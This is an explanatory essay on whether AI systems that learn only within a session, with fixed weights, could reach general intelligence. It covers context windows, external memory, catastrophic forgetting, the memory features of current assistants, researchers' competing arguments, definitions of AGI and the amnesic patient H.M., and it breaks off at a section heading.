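# Could AI systems that learn only within a session reach general intelligence? The argument from the lack of online learning

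## What does learning only within a session mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The developer trains the model before release and, in most products, does not change it while people use it. If a person corrects the assistant on Monday, it may therefore make the same mistake on Tuesday, unless other software saved the correction and included it in the model's input. Some researchers think that a system of this kind cannot reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and carry out the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Others think that long sessions and good notes will be enough. Much of the disagreement is about where a system keeps what it has learned.

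### Weights, activations and the context window

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random. In training, the developer's software gives the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of steps of this procedure, called gradient descent, the weights hold the model's knowledge of grammar and geography and its skill at programming. Each fact depends on many weights that also help store other facts. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, equates a model's knowledge with a snapshot of its current weights.

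Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input on the way to its output. The network receives text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. The user's messages, the model's replies, attached documents and web search results all have to fit into it.

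These windows have become large. One of Google's older models can hold two million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's count. How much working experience fits depends on how it is recorded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work, and ten million about six hours. Text and audio need far fewer tokens, and by the same estimate about 40 million might hold several months of work.

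### A correction on its way through the system

Suppose an accountant asks an AI model for a budget, and the model assumes that her firm's financial year begins in January. She replies that it begins in April, which adds perhaps a dozen tokens to the context. When the model writes its next answer, a mechanism called attention lets each new token draw on the activations of earlier ones, including hers, so the new budget starts in April. Later answers in the same session will normally use April too, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

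When the session ends, the server discards the activations, and the next session opens with an empty context. The weights are unchanged, so the model will probably guess January again. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The correction can also be lost during a long session. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its context, may replace older text with a summary to make room, and the summary may leave out April.

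The chat log may well survive on a server, but it has no effect on the model unless something reads it back. For the correction to matter next week, a program must save it where a later session can read it, the developer must train a later model on it, or the system must change its weights while in use. Counting the session's context, learning can be kept in four places.

| Place | Who makes the change | How long it takes | What it reaches |
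|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | The user, the tools and the model, by adding text | Seconds | That session |
| External memory: notes, files, code, databases | The model, its harness or the user | Seconds to a day | Later sessions that can read the same store, usually those of one user or team |
| The next model | The developer, by training | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new model |
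| Weights updated during use | An update rule that runs with the model, or training that the developer repeats while the model is in service | Seconds to hours | Every session that runs on the changed weights, which may be one user's copy or everybody's |

External memory affects the model only through the context of a later session. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020. A program searches the stored text for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. The accountant's correction may still not change the answer, because the software may not save it, the search may not find it, or the model may answer January even with the correction in its context.

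Training the next model reaches the most people, which makes it a poor way to handle her correction. Other users don't need a fact about one firm's calendar, and the firm may not want them to have it. A correction that thousands of users make, such as one to an outdated tax rate, is a better candidate.

Models that update their weights during use are still mostly found in research. In Titans, a design that Google Research first published in December 2024, a small memory module changes its own weights as surprising input arrives, while the main model stays fixed. But changed weights last only if somebody saves them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them during a session. Its best edit raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2%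 to 63.8%, but every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

### Words for learning

The model's handling of "April" is an example of in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in its context window, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as one firm's past budgets. In low-rank adaptation, a variant that takes less computing power, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

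In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from a program that checks an answer or from people's judgements. Online learning is defined by its timing, with the system updating its weights from each new experience, or each small batch, as it arrives. Reinforcement learning can be online, but developers mostly apply it to language models in large rounds before release. Praise that a user gives during a chat does not change the weights at that moment, though the developer may use it later.

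Writers agree that "continual learning" means gaining knowledge and skills over a long period without losing earlier ones, but they disagree on whether the weights have to change. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a seminar of continual-learning researchers, describes a field that long concentrated on "in-weight learning", or updating a single model's parameters. Transformer also takes the strict view that a model learns only by updating its weights. On that view, an assistant that consults a database of old chats is only checking its notes.

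The companies use the word "learning" more loosely. Anthropic's developer documentation lists "cross-conversation learning" among the uses of a tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a memory directory, although the tool changes only those files. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that lets ChatGPT learn from many conversations. Some researchers now treat changes to stored memory or context and changes to a model's weights as two forms of learning. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a stored memory for quick adaptation and occasional weight updates for slow consolidation. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the model's parameters as "slow" weights and its optimised context as "fast" ones.

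If continual learning requires weight updates during use, an assistant with fixed weights lacks it almost by definition, and whether the lack matters is still an open question. If notes count, the claim that present systems cannot learn continually becomes an empirical claim about how well the notes work. Evidence that a system lacks continual learning in the first sense does not by itself show that it lacks it in the second.

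### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle to updating the weights after every conversation is that new training can damage old knowledge. A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the network predicts a café bill by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by another, then adding the results. Both weights start at zero. The network is first trained on a single bill, one coffee and one cake for 5 euros. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally until each is 2.5 and the prediction is correct. The network is then trained only on a second bill, one coffee for 4 euros. This bill has no cake, so the coffee weight rises to 4 and the cake weight stays at 2.5. The network now predicts the second bill correctly but predicts 6.50 euros for the first. Training on both bills together would have found weights of 4 and 1,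 which fit both, so the network forgot the first bill because of the order of training, not because it lacked capacity.

On a larger scale, this effect is called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. Dorovatas and colleagues cite work on it from 1989. A language model stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so training on one subject can disturb others that seem unrelated. People forget too, but mostly gradually. The usual explanation, which Transformer summarises, is that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Engineers have partial remedies for forgetting in networks, such as mixing old examples in with the new.

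Training in large batches before release avoids much of the problem. A batch is a set of examples whose errors the software averages before it adjusts the weights. If a batch mixes law, cooking and Python, an adjustment that improves the cooking by ruining the Python does poorly on the batch as a whole. Averaging also reduces the effect of quirks in any single example, whereas one user's correction is a very small sample and may be wrong.

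If a model updated itself on all user feedback, Transformer points out, hostile users could easily train it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training. In a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan observed that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. A developer that keeps the weights fixed after testing knows that users are getting the model it tested. Fixed weights are also cheaper to run, because one copy can serve many users at once.

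A developer can update a model without starting from scratch, by continuing to train the existing weights on a mix of old and new data. Transformer describes this workaround, but the same article overstates the case when it says that an update means retraining the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The developer still has to do this training, because what the accountant types in a session, such as "April", does not change the weights.

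### Memory in the leading assistants at the end of 2026

All three big assistants now carry information from one session to the next. Their makers' documentation describes storing text and retrieving it, but does not mention changing the weights for each user.

OpenAI began in April 2024 with saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly on a clear cue such as "remember". These notes went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through the chat history and rewrites the stored memories. The June 2026 release made this process much more capable. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after July to say that the user went there. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible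 sources. It says that memory does not retain every detail, and that ChatGPT looks for old context only when this is likely to improve the response. It also says that OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches this off, so external memory can contribute to the next model. By default, OpenAI does not use data from business accounts this way.

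Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can start from the new date, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can open any topic and edit or delete it. An older version, still used by a small number of organisations, updates a single summary every 24 hours. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their past chats. Since August 2026, the same memory has served both ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. This memory is close to what the accountant needs, provided the software saves her correction as a topic or she tells it to.

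In February 2026, Google extended Gemini's use of past chats to free users outside Europe (9to5Google, 2026). Subscribers can also connect Gmail, Google Photos and other services. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini 3 has a window of a million tokens, and that a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which the system selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant and places those in the window. Google does not train its models directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries and excerpts that helped to produce them. Venkatachary acknowledges weaknesses, including overlooked corrections. For example, a user tells Gemini, "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later it recommends a steakhouse.

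## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Recommending a steakhouse to somebody who rarely eats steak is a nuisance and little more. Some researchers, however, see a much larger limit in the same design. They think that a system which cannot keep what it learns will never match the range of human intelligence. They seldom argue the case step by step, but most versions of it rest on four premises:

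1. General intelligence includes gaining knowledge and skills that are absent from one's training.
2. Gaining them requires testing ideas by one's own experiments and keeping the results, so that later learning builds on them.
3. Only weight updates keep results in that way.
4. Deployed language models do not update their weights.

If all four are true, deployed language models are not generally intelligent, and scaling alone will not make them so. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, but the larger models' weights would still be fixed once deployed.

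Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that shows how the premises fit together. A biologist told him that her work had lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and have other small tasks of their own, and nobody wants to build a training pipeline for each task.

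A new technician learns this skill over some weeks by guessing and checking her guesses with a colleague. Her education did not include this laboratory's slides (premise 1), and she learned to read them by trying, observing the result and remembering it (premise 2). "Experiment" need mean no more than this in the argument. A language model in her place could write notes on what macrophages look like. But according to premise 3, such notes are not equivalent to the skill she learned, and according to premise 4, the model has nothing better than notes.

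Premise 4 is the only premise that a software release could make false, and it already has exceptions. Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers, learns online from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. But it learns only which edits people accept. Developers may also use old sessions to train the next model.

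Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), working at Meta, argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that developers run that kind of learning. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose the training method and judge the result, and the model has no part in this. The researchers say that current AI "outsources" its learning to human experts and that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing". On this reading, premise 4 concerns who runs the learning as well as when it happens.

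### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the premises in some form draw different conclusions from them. The most modest conclusion is that fixed-weight systems are less useful than human employees. Patel made this the main point of an essay he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. They might start out better than an average person, he wrote, but they did not improve with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. He rewrote one, showed the model his version, and the next suggestion was good. By the end of the session, the model had lost that understanding of his style.

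Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on the podcast that most white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stopped. One user's frustration with the models of early 2025 can't settle that dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problems Patel had using models for his podcast, but that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use feature. He added that other weaknesses held the models back in most useful work. In software engineering, he said, they failed because they were bad at acting independently or got confused.

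The shortfall claim, which is stronger, is that fixed-weight systems will not reach general intelligence, however far developers scale them. Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said of large language models (LLMs), "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports. According to the same article, however, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The shortfall claim is a forecast about what will happen in practice, so it could come true because notes and long contexts stay clumsy, even if a better way of arranging them would have worked.

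Whether a system that cannot replace employees also falls short of general intelligence depends on how one defines general intelligence. Patel suggested in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should mean the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By that definition, a system that cannot replace employees is not AGI. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems could agree with Patel about office work and still consider the models generally intelligent.

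The strongest conclusion, the impossibility claim, is that no fixed-weight system could reach general intelligence even in principle, whatever its context window and whatever notes it keeps. This requires the "only" in premise 3 to hold without exception. One fixed-weight system that mastered a new profession from its own notes would refute the claim, although the employee claim might still hold if the system took ten years to do it. Dupoux and colleagues do not go so far, and most of what Patel says is about usefulness. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, comes closer, arguing that a network with fixed weights cannot stand in for a learning algorithm that keeps running.

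### Why a general intelligence would have to keep learning

Premise 1 sounds obvious, but it conflicts with the usual idea of AGI as a machine that can already do everything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, objected to this idea in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that by this standard "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old who doesn't know very much but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

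Sutskever in effect makes premise 1 part of the definition by describing an intelligent system as one that can learn any job. But a fixed-weight model would also meet this definition if it could learn medicine from a very long context, so premise 3 still needs a separate defense.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, bases his case for premise 1 on the complexity of the world. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Under their "big world hypothesis", no agent and no simulation can come close to matching the complexity of the world, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation, and the agent has to keep revising it.

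A bakery's sales forecast shows why revision helps a very small model. Suppose the model predicts daily sales with a single number, and the bakery sells 100 loaves a day in winter and 200 in summer. A fixed forecast of 150 is wrong by 50 loaves every day. If the forecast instead moves halfway towards the actual figure each evening, it is wrong by 100 loaves on the first day of summer, 50 on the second and 25 on the third, and by less than one from the eighth day. A larger model could store both seasons' figures and do without the revisions. But sales could also change because a rival opens across the street or the town floods, and if the hypothesis is right, there is always something more that the model has no room for.

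Sutton regards this as common sense. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital, and nobody needed the adjective until recently. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits the hypothesis, since a simulator that produces practice data is also smaller than the world. However, the hypothesis supports only the need to keep revising something, which need not be the model's weights. The bakery could keep its forecast on a slip of paper and correct the slip. An argument against fixed-weight models needs a reason why the slip of paper would not be enough in harder cases, and that reason is again premise 3.

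Dupoux and colleagues make a related point about training data. No training set covers every case that real life produces, and the data also change over time. A system that meets a case outside its training data may fail in unpredictable ways, whereas an animal adapts by learning from whatever is in front of it. They compare such systems with children, who switch between watching, trying, asking and imagining without an engineer telling them which to do. The example of animals and children is good evidence that one kind of learner copes with novelty, but it can't show that no other kind would. Dupoux and colleagues also assume that autonomous learning is important instead of arguing for it.

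A stricter version of premise 1 requires the learning to be fast. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then played against itself for an estimated 60,000 years of game time to reach the top league. Even a person who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Its human opponents could also study its habits and adjust between games, which AlphaStar did not do.

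The example points to two faults. AlphaStar did not learn during its matches, which is the fault premise 4 describes. It also learned slowly. It needed thousands of years of play to improve, so updating its weights after each match would hardly have helped. Fixed weights and slow learning often occur together in present systems, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

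### Why notes might not be enough

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Patel defends with a thought experiment about learning the saxophone. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails, the teacher improves the notes. Patel thinks this would never work, however good the notes became. He repeated the example in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with an endless line of students who write the notes themselves. He concluded that AIs that have to write Markdown files, a simple kind of text document, from session to session will not perform whole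 jobs as competently as people.

The analogy is persuasive partly because it uses a saxophone, and control of breath and fingers is much harder to put into words than a budget or a computer program. Each student in the line is also a complete beginner, whereas a language model begins every session with everything it learned in training. The model may be more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and is given a page about the band's habits, which would help her a good deal. Whether most jobs are more like learning the instrument or joining the band is an empirical question.

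Patel accepts part of this. He expects summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which is unusually easy to put into text. But he had seen them fail in software engineering too, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard for because the session summary had left out the reason for it. A better summary would have included the reason, so this example is evidence against the notes of 2025, not against notes in general.

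Patel's mid-2026 essay on learning on the job has a more technical argument. The temporary store that a model builds up from its context grows with every token, and Patel does not think it can keep growing as the model gathers experience from more and more users. People instead compress what happens to them into intuitions, which helps them generalise. Patel mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. On this account, learning belongs in the weights because they have no room for the transcript, which forces the learner to work out what mattered.

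Patel acknowledges a serious difficulty in the same essay, which is that gradient descent needs far more examples than a model needs to learn something within its context. A session that gives a person plenty to learn from may still contain too little to train a more capable model. If developers used present methods to move each user's lessons into the weights, they would lose the speed that made the session useful. Patel's version of premise 3 is thus partly a research programme, because lasting skill should go into the weights but nobody has a good way to put one employee's worth of experience there. He thinks such a method will be needed most in fields such as politics or business, where a model cannot replay the same situation thousands of times.

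Others doubt the problem is so deep. Transformer reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested continual learning may be less difficult than it seems. Greenblatt compared Patel's account of human learning with reinforcement learning and concluded that the two differ in degree. A person at work notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. A model could do the same by updating its weights, but it is currently worse at reliably judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt said both abilities were improving. He also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning instead.

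### What else is missing

The critics disagree about how much would change if a model did update its weights during use. Dupoux and colleagues treat the updates as one component of a larger design. Their System A learns by observation. It predicts what it will see or hear next and uses its errors to build a model of the world, much as a language model learns from text. Their System B learns by acting and adjusts its behaviour according to the results, as an infant does when learning to walk. System B would need enormous numbers of attempts on its own, but System A can reduce that number by predicting what an action will do. System B can also find useful observations for System A, which cannot choose its own data.

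A controller, System M, decides which of the two should learn, from what, and when. It monitors simple signals such as surprise and uncertainty. For example, if the agent's predictions keep failing, System M might direct it to explore, store the new experiences in a separate memory, and later replay them for System A to learn from. In AI development today, engineers do this work by hand.

System M is fixed, and the paper compares it to a product of evolution. An outer process would run many simulated agents through whole lifetimes, score them, and adjust the starting point and the controller of the next generation. This could take millions of simulated lifetimes, since each counts as only one data point. Because System M is fixed, the design doesn't support the idea that everything in an intelligent system must keep changing. It also includes a store of past episodes, so it doesn't support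 the idea that everything worth keeping must go into the weights. The paper objects that present models have no internal mechanism for choosing what to learn. It describes methods that adapt a model while it runs as minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language at the equivalent stage.

Sutskever instead thinks the fundamental trouble is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says that today's models are like a more extreme version of the first. He also describes a model that fixes a bug and introduces another, then fixes that one and brings back the first. The first bug is still in the model's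 context, so the failure can't be due to the session ending.

If Sutskever is right, a model that updated its weights every night might just store lessons it had drawn badly. He says a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours because she can sense at once how well she is doing, without waiting for a final score. He believes that some principle of machine learning would give machines the same ability, and that humans prove it exists, but he would not say on the podcast what he thinks it is.

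Waymo's robotaxis partly support his argument. Unlike a chatbot, the system learns from doing the task itself, and it has more than 200 million miles of driving experience. The writer for Transformer needed only 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a driving licence in Florida. Learning from deployment has made the cars capable, but they still don't learn from as little driving as a teenager does.

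Sutton and Javed are more confident about the mechanics. They call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, their version of the standard training procedure. If this holds at the size of a frontier model, it removes an obstacle that others regard as central. Solving forgetting would still leave much to build, since Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. LeCun also objects to the models' architecture. His company, AMI Labs, works on systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form rather than predicting words.

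### Forecasts and changes of mind

None of the four premises includes an estimate of how long the problem will last. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Sutskever expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. In June 2025 Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

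Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he would put even odds on the end of 2028. He agreed with much of Patel's account but expected AI programmers to speed up AI research, so that ideas that might have arrived in 2032 would come years sooner. In his scenario, progress is gradual and doesn't depend on a single breakthrough. Developers fine-tune their models every week and later every day, on more and more data from real work, until more elegant methods replace this stopgap.

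Patel rejected that route in December 2025. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would discover how to build a machine that had them. He also thought the companies' own behaviour undercut the idea that models would soon learn on the job. They were paying for environments in which models practised using web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if that were true. One reply is that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers but not for the many skills specific to one firm. At the time, he expected human-level continual learning in 5 to 10 years and AGI within a decade or two.

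Eleven months later Patel had changed his mind about the route. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away. He now expected AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. Earlier that year he would have said this would take at least most of a decade. He cited AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had spent three months inside the company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

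However, Patel repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days after the essay, that the models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive. He called it totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The two positions are consistent. Programs can check much of the work in AI research, so a fixed-weight model might be good enough at it to help design a successor that learns on the job, even if the model would be a poor employee in most offices.

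## Does general intelligence require lasting learning?

A system that could help design its own successor but could not hold down an office job might count as generally intelligent under some definitions but not others. Some definitions make premise 1 true automatically because they require lasting learning. Under others, we have to find out whether a system can meet the definition without it.

### Definitions that leave the question open

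In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions, such as a maze or a stock market. Their formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

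Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Nobody can calculate the exact weighted total, because no program can find K for every environment.

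The agent in this formula is only a rule that turns everything observed so far into the next action. A network that updates its weights follows such a rule, and so does a fixed-weight model that keeps its whole history in the context window. If the two always act alike, they get the same score. Retention still affects the score. Suppose an environment shows the agent a door code on the first day and rewards it for entering the code on the hundredth. An agent that forgets everything overnight and has nowhere to store notes will miss the reward. How much this lowers its total score depends on how many such environments there are and how simple they are.

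François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If one system needs 20 hands to learn an unfamiliar card game and another needs 20,000, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up playing equally well.

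Chollet's definition therefore includes gaining new skills, as premise 1 requires, but not keeping them. A model that learned each game in 20 hands and forgot it when the session ended would do very well on a series of unrelated games. It would do worse if each game built on the one before, because it would have to play the earlier hands again, although a good page of notes might let it skip most of them.

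Other definitions refer to work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Patel's threshold of 95% of knowledge-work jobs is a stricter version. Whether such a system needs lasting learning depends on the jobs, so Patel's evidence from offices and laboratories is relevant. Translating unrelated documents may require little lasting learning, while running a three-year lawsuit requires a lot. But a system that did the work using its notes would also meet these definitions.

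### Definitions that include memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking. They reject economic definitions because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. To measure breadth and depth, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. They list ten abilities worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

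Storage means taking in and keeping new information from recent experience. In the sample tasks, a user asks the system to recall an address from earlier in the day, summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed that week. Retrieval, a separate ability, is how well a system draws on what it already knows.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 points for general knowledge. Both models scored zero for storage. The project's website still showed these two results in August 2026, so the zero applies to systems more than a year old. ChatGPT could already save memories when GPT-5 came out, which suggests that the graders either left this feature out or did not count it as storage.

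Hendrycks and colleagues call such features "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. They argue that long context windows cover for missing storage but need a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be a small added module whose weights keep adjusting to new experience. However, the sample tasks only check what the system can recall and do later. If a system passed them all by using a well-kept file, it would be hard to justify failing it without a further rule about where memories must be stored.

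Since storage is worth ten points, a system with none can score at most 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks this is too generous and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one very low score drags down the rest. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero has an ordinary average of 90 but a geometric mean of 0. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of the point and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, because a system with 90 points and no storage would still have a form of amnesia.

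Khoja, one of their co-authors, expects the gap to close fairly soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write that storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models, and that ordinary engineering can probably supply everything else on the list. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a system scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a system would need more than half of the storage points even if it were perfect in everything else.

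In the essay *Real AGI*, "REAL" stands for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning, and the learning has to continue from ongoing experience. The essay's reason is that a fully general intelligence can think about anything, including topics that were not in its training data.

| Definition | Must the system keep what it learns? | Must its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | No, but forgetting costs reward in some environments | No |
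| Chollet: efficiency in gaining skills | No, but forgetting costs efficiency when tasks build on each other | No |
| Economic: most valuable work | Only if enough jobs require it | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Yes, for any score above 90 | No, though they suggest it as a solution |
| *Real AGI* | Yes | Not explicitly |

Under the last two definitions, a system without lasting learning cannot be a full AGI, whatever experiments show. But we can infer little from this about what the system could do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an AI that can do all AI research without human help might arrive before AGI as they define it. None of the five definitions makes premise 3 true, because none rules out storing what the system learns in a file.

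### The case of H.M.

Human amnesia offers some evidence on whether intelligence requires lasting learning. In September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of a 27-year-old man's brain. The patient, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008, had epilepsy so severe that he could no longer work. The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form new conscious memories of facts and events, apart from a few fragments.

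Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, describe an examination of H.M. 19 months after his operation. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had just been talking to another doctor but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Yet his IQ had risen from 104 shortly before the operation to 112, and a long series of tests found no loss in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report an IQ of 118 in 1962. They think the improvement may have come from fewer small seizures, since before the operation he had up to 12 in a two-hour testing session.

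H.M.'s scores on a separate memory scale, on which 100 is also average, were 67 in 1955 and 64 in 1962. An IQ test hardly measures whether a person can learn something on one day and use it on another, so a patient can lose this ability and keep his IQ. H.M. would have lost most of the points for storage on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use. His case shows that reasoning can survive without new conscious memories, but it can't settle whether "general intelligence" should mean reasoning alone.

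H.M. was not the only such patient. Another of Scoville's patients, a 47-year-old doctor, had an IQ of 122 after a similar operation and could describe his medical training in detail. He had been in his current hospital for six weeks but thought he had arrived the night before. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe. Their average IQ was 105, and they had problems only with memory. However, *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* attributes language deficits to H.M. himself, although his IQ was still 112 when he was over 70.

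One of the tests he passed involved learning by trial and error. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The examiner says only whether each choice was right, and changes the rule after ten correct choices in a row. In 1962, H.M. found each of the three rules twice within 84 cards. He made unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule, and Milner and colleagues think his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a rule that had stopped working. Afterwards he believed he had used the same rule throughout. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of task, which Hendrycks and colleagues include under on-the-spot reasoning. A lack of long-term storage can't explain that failure, since H.M. did well without it.

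### What H.M. could still learn

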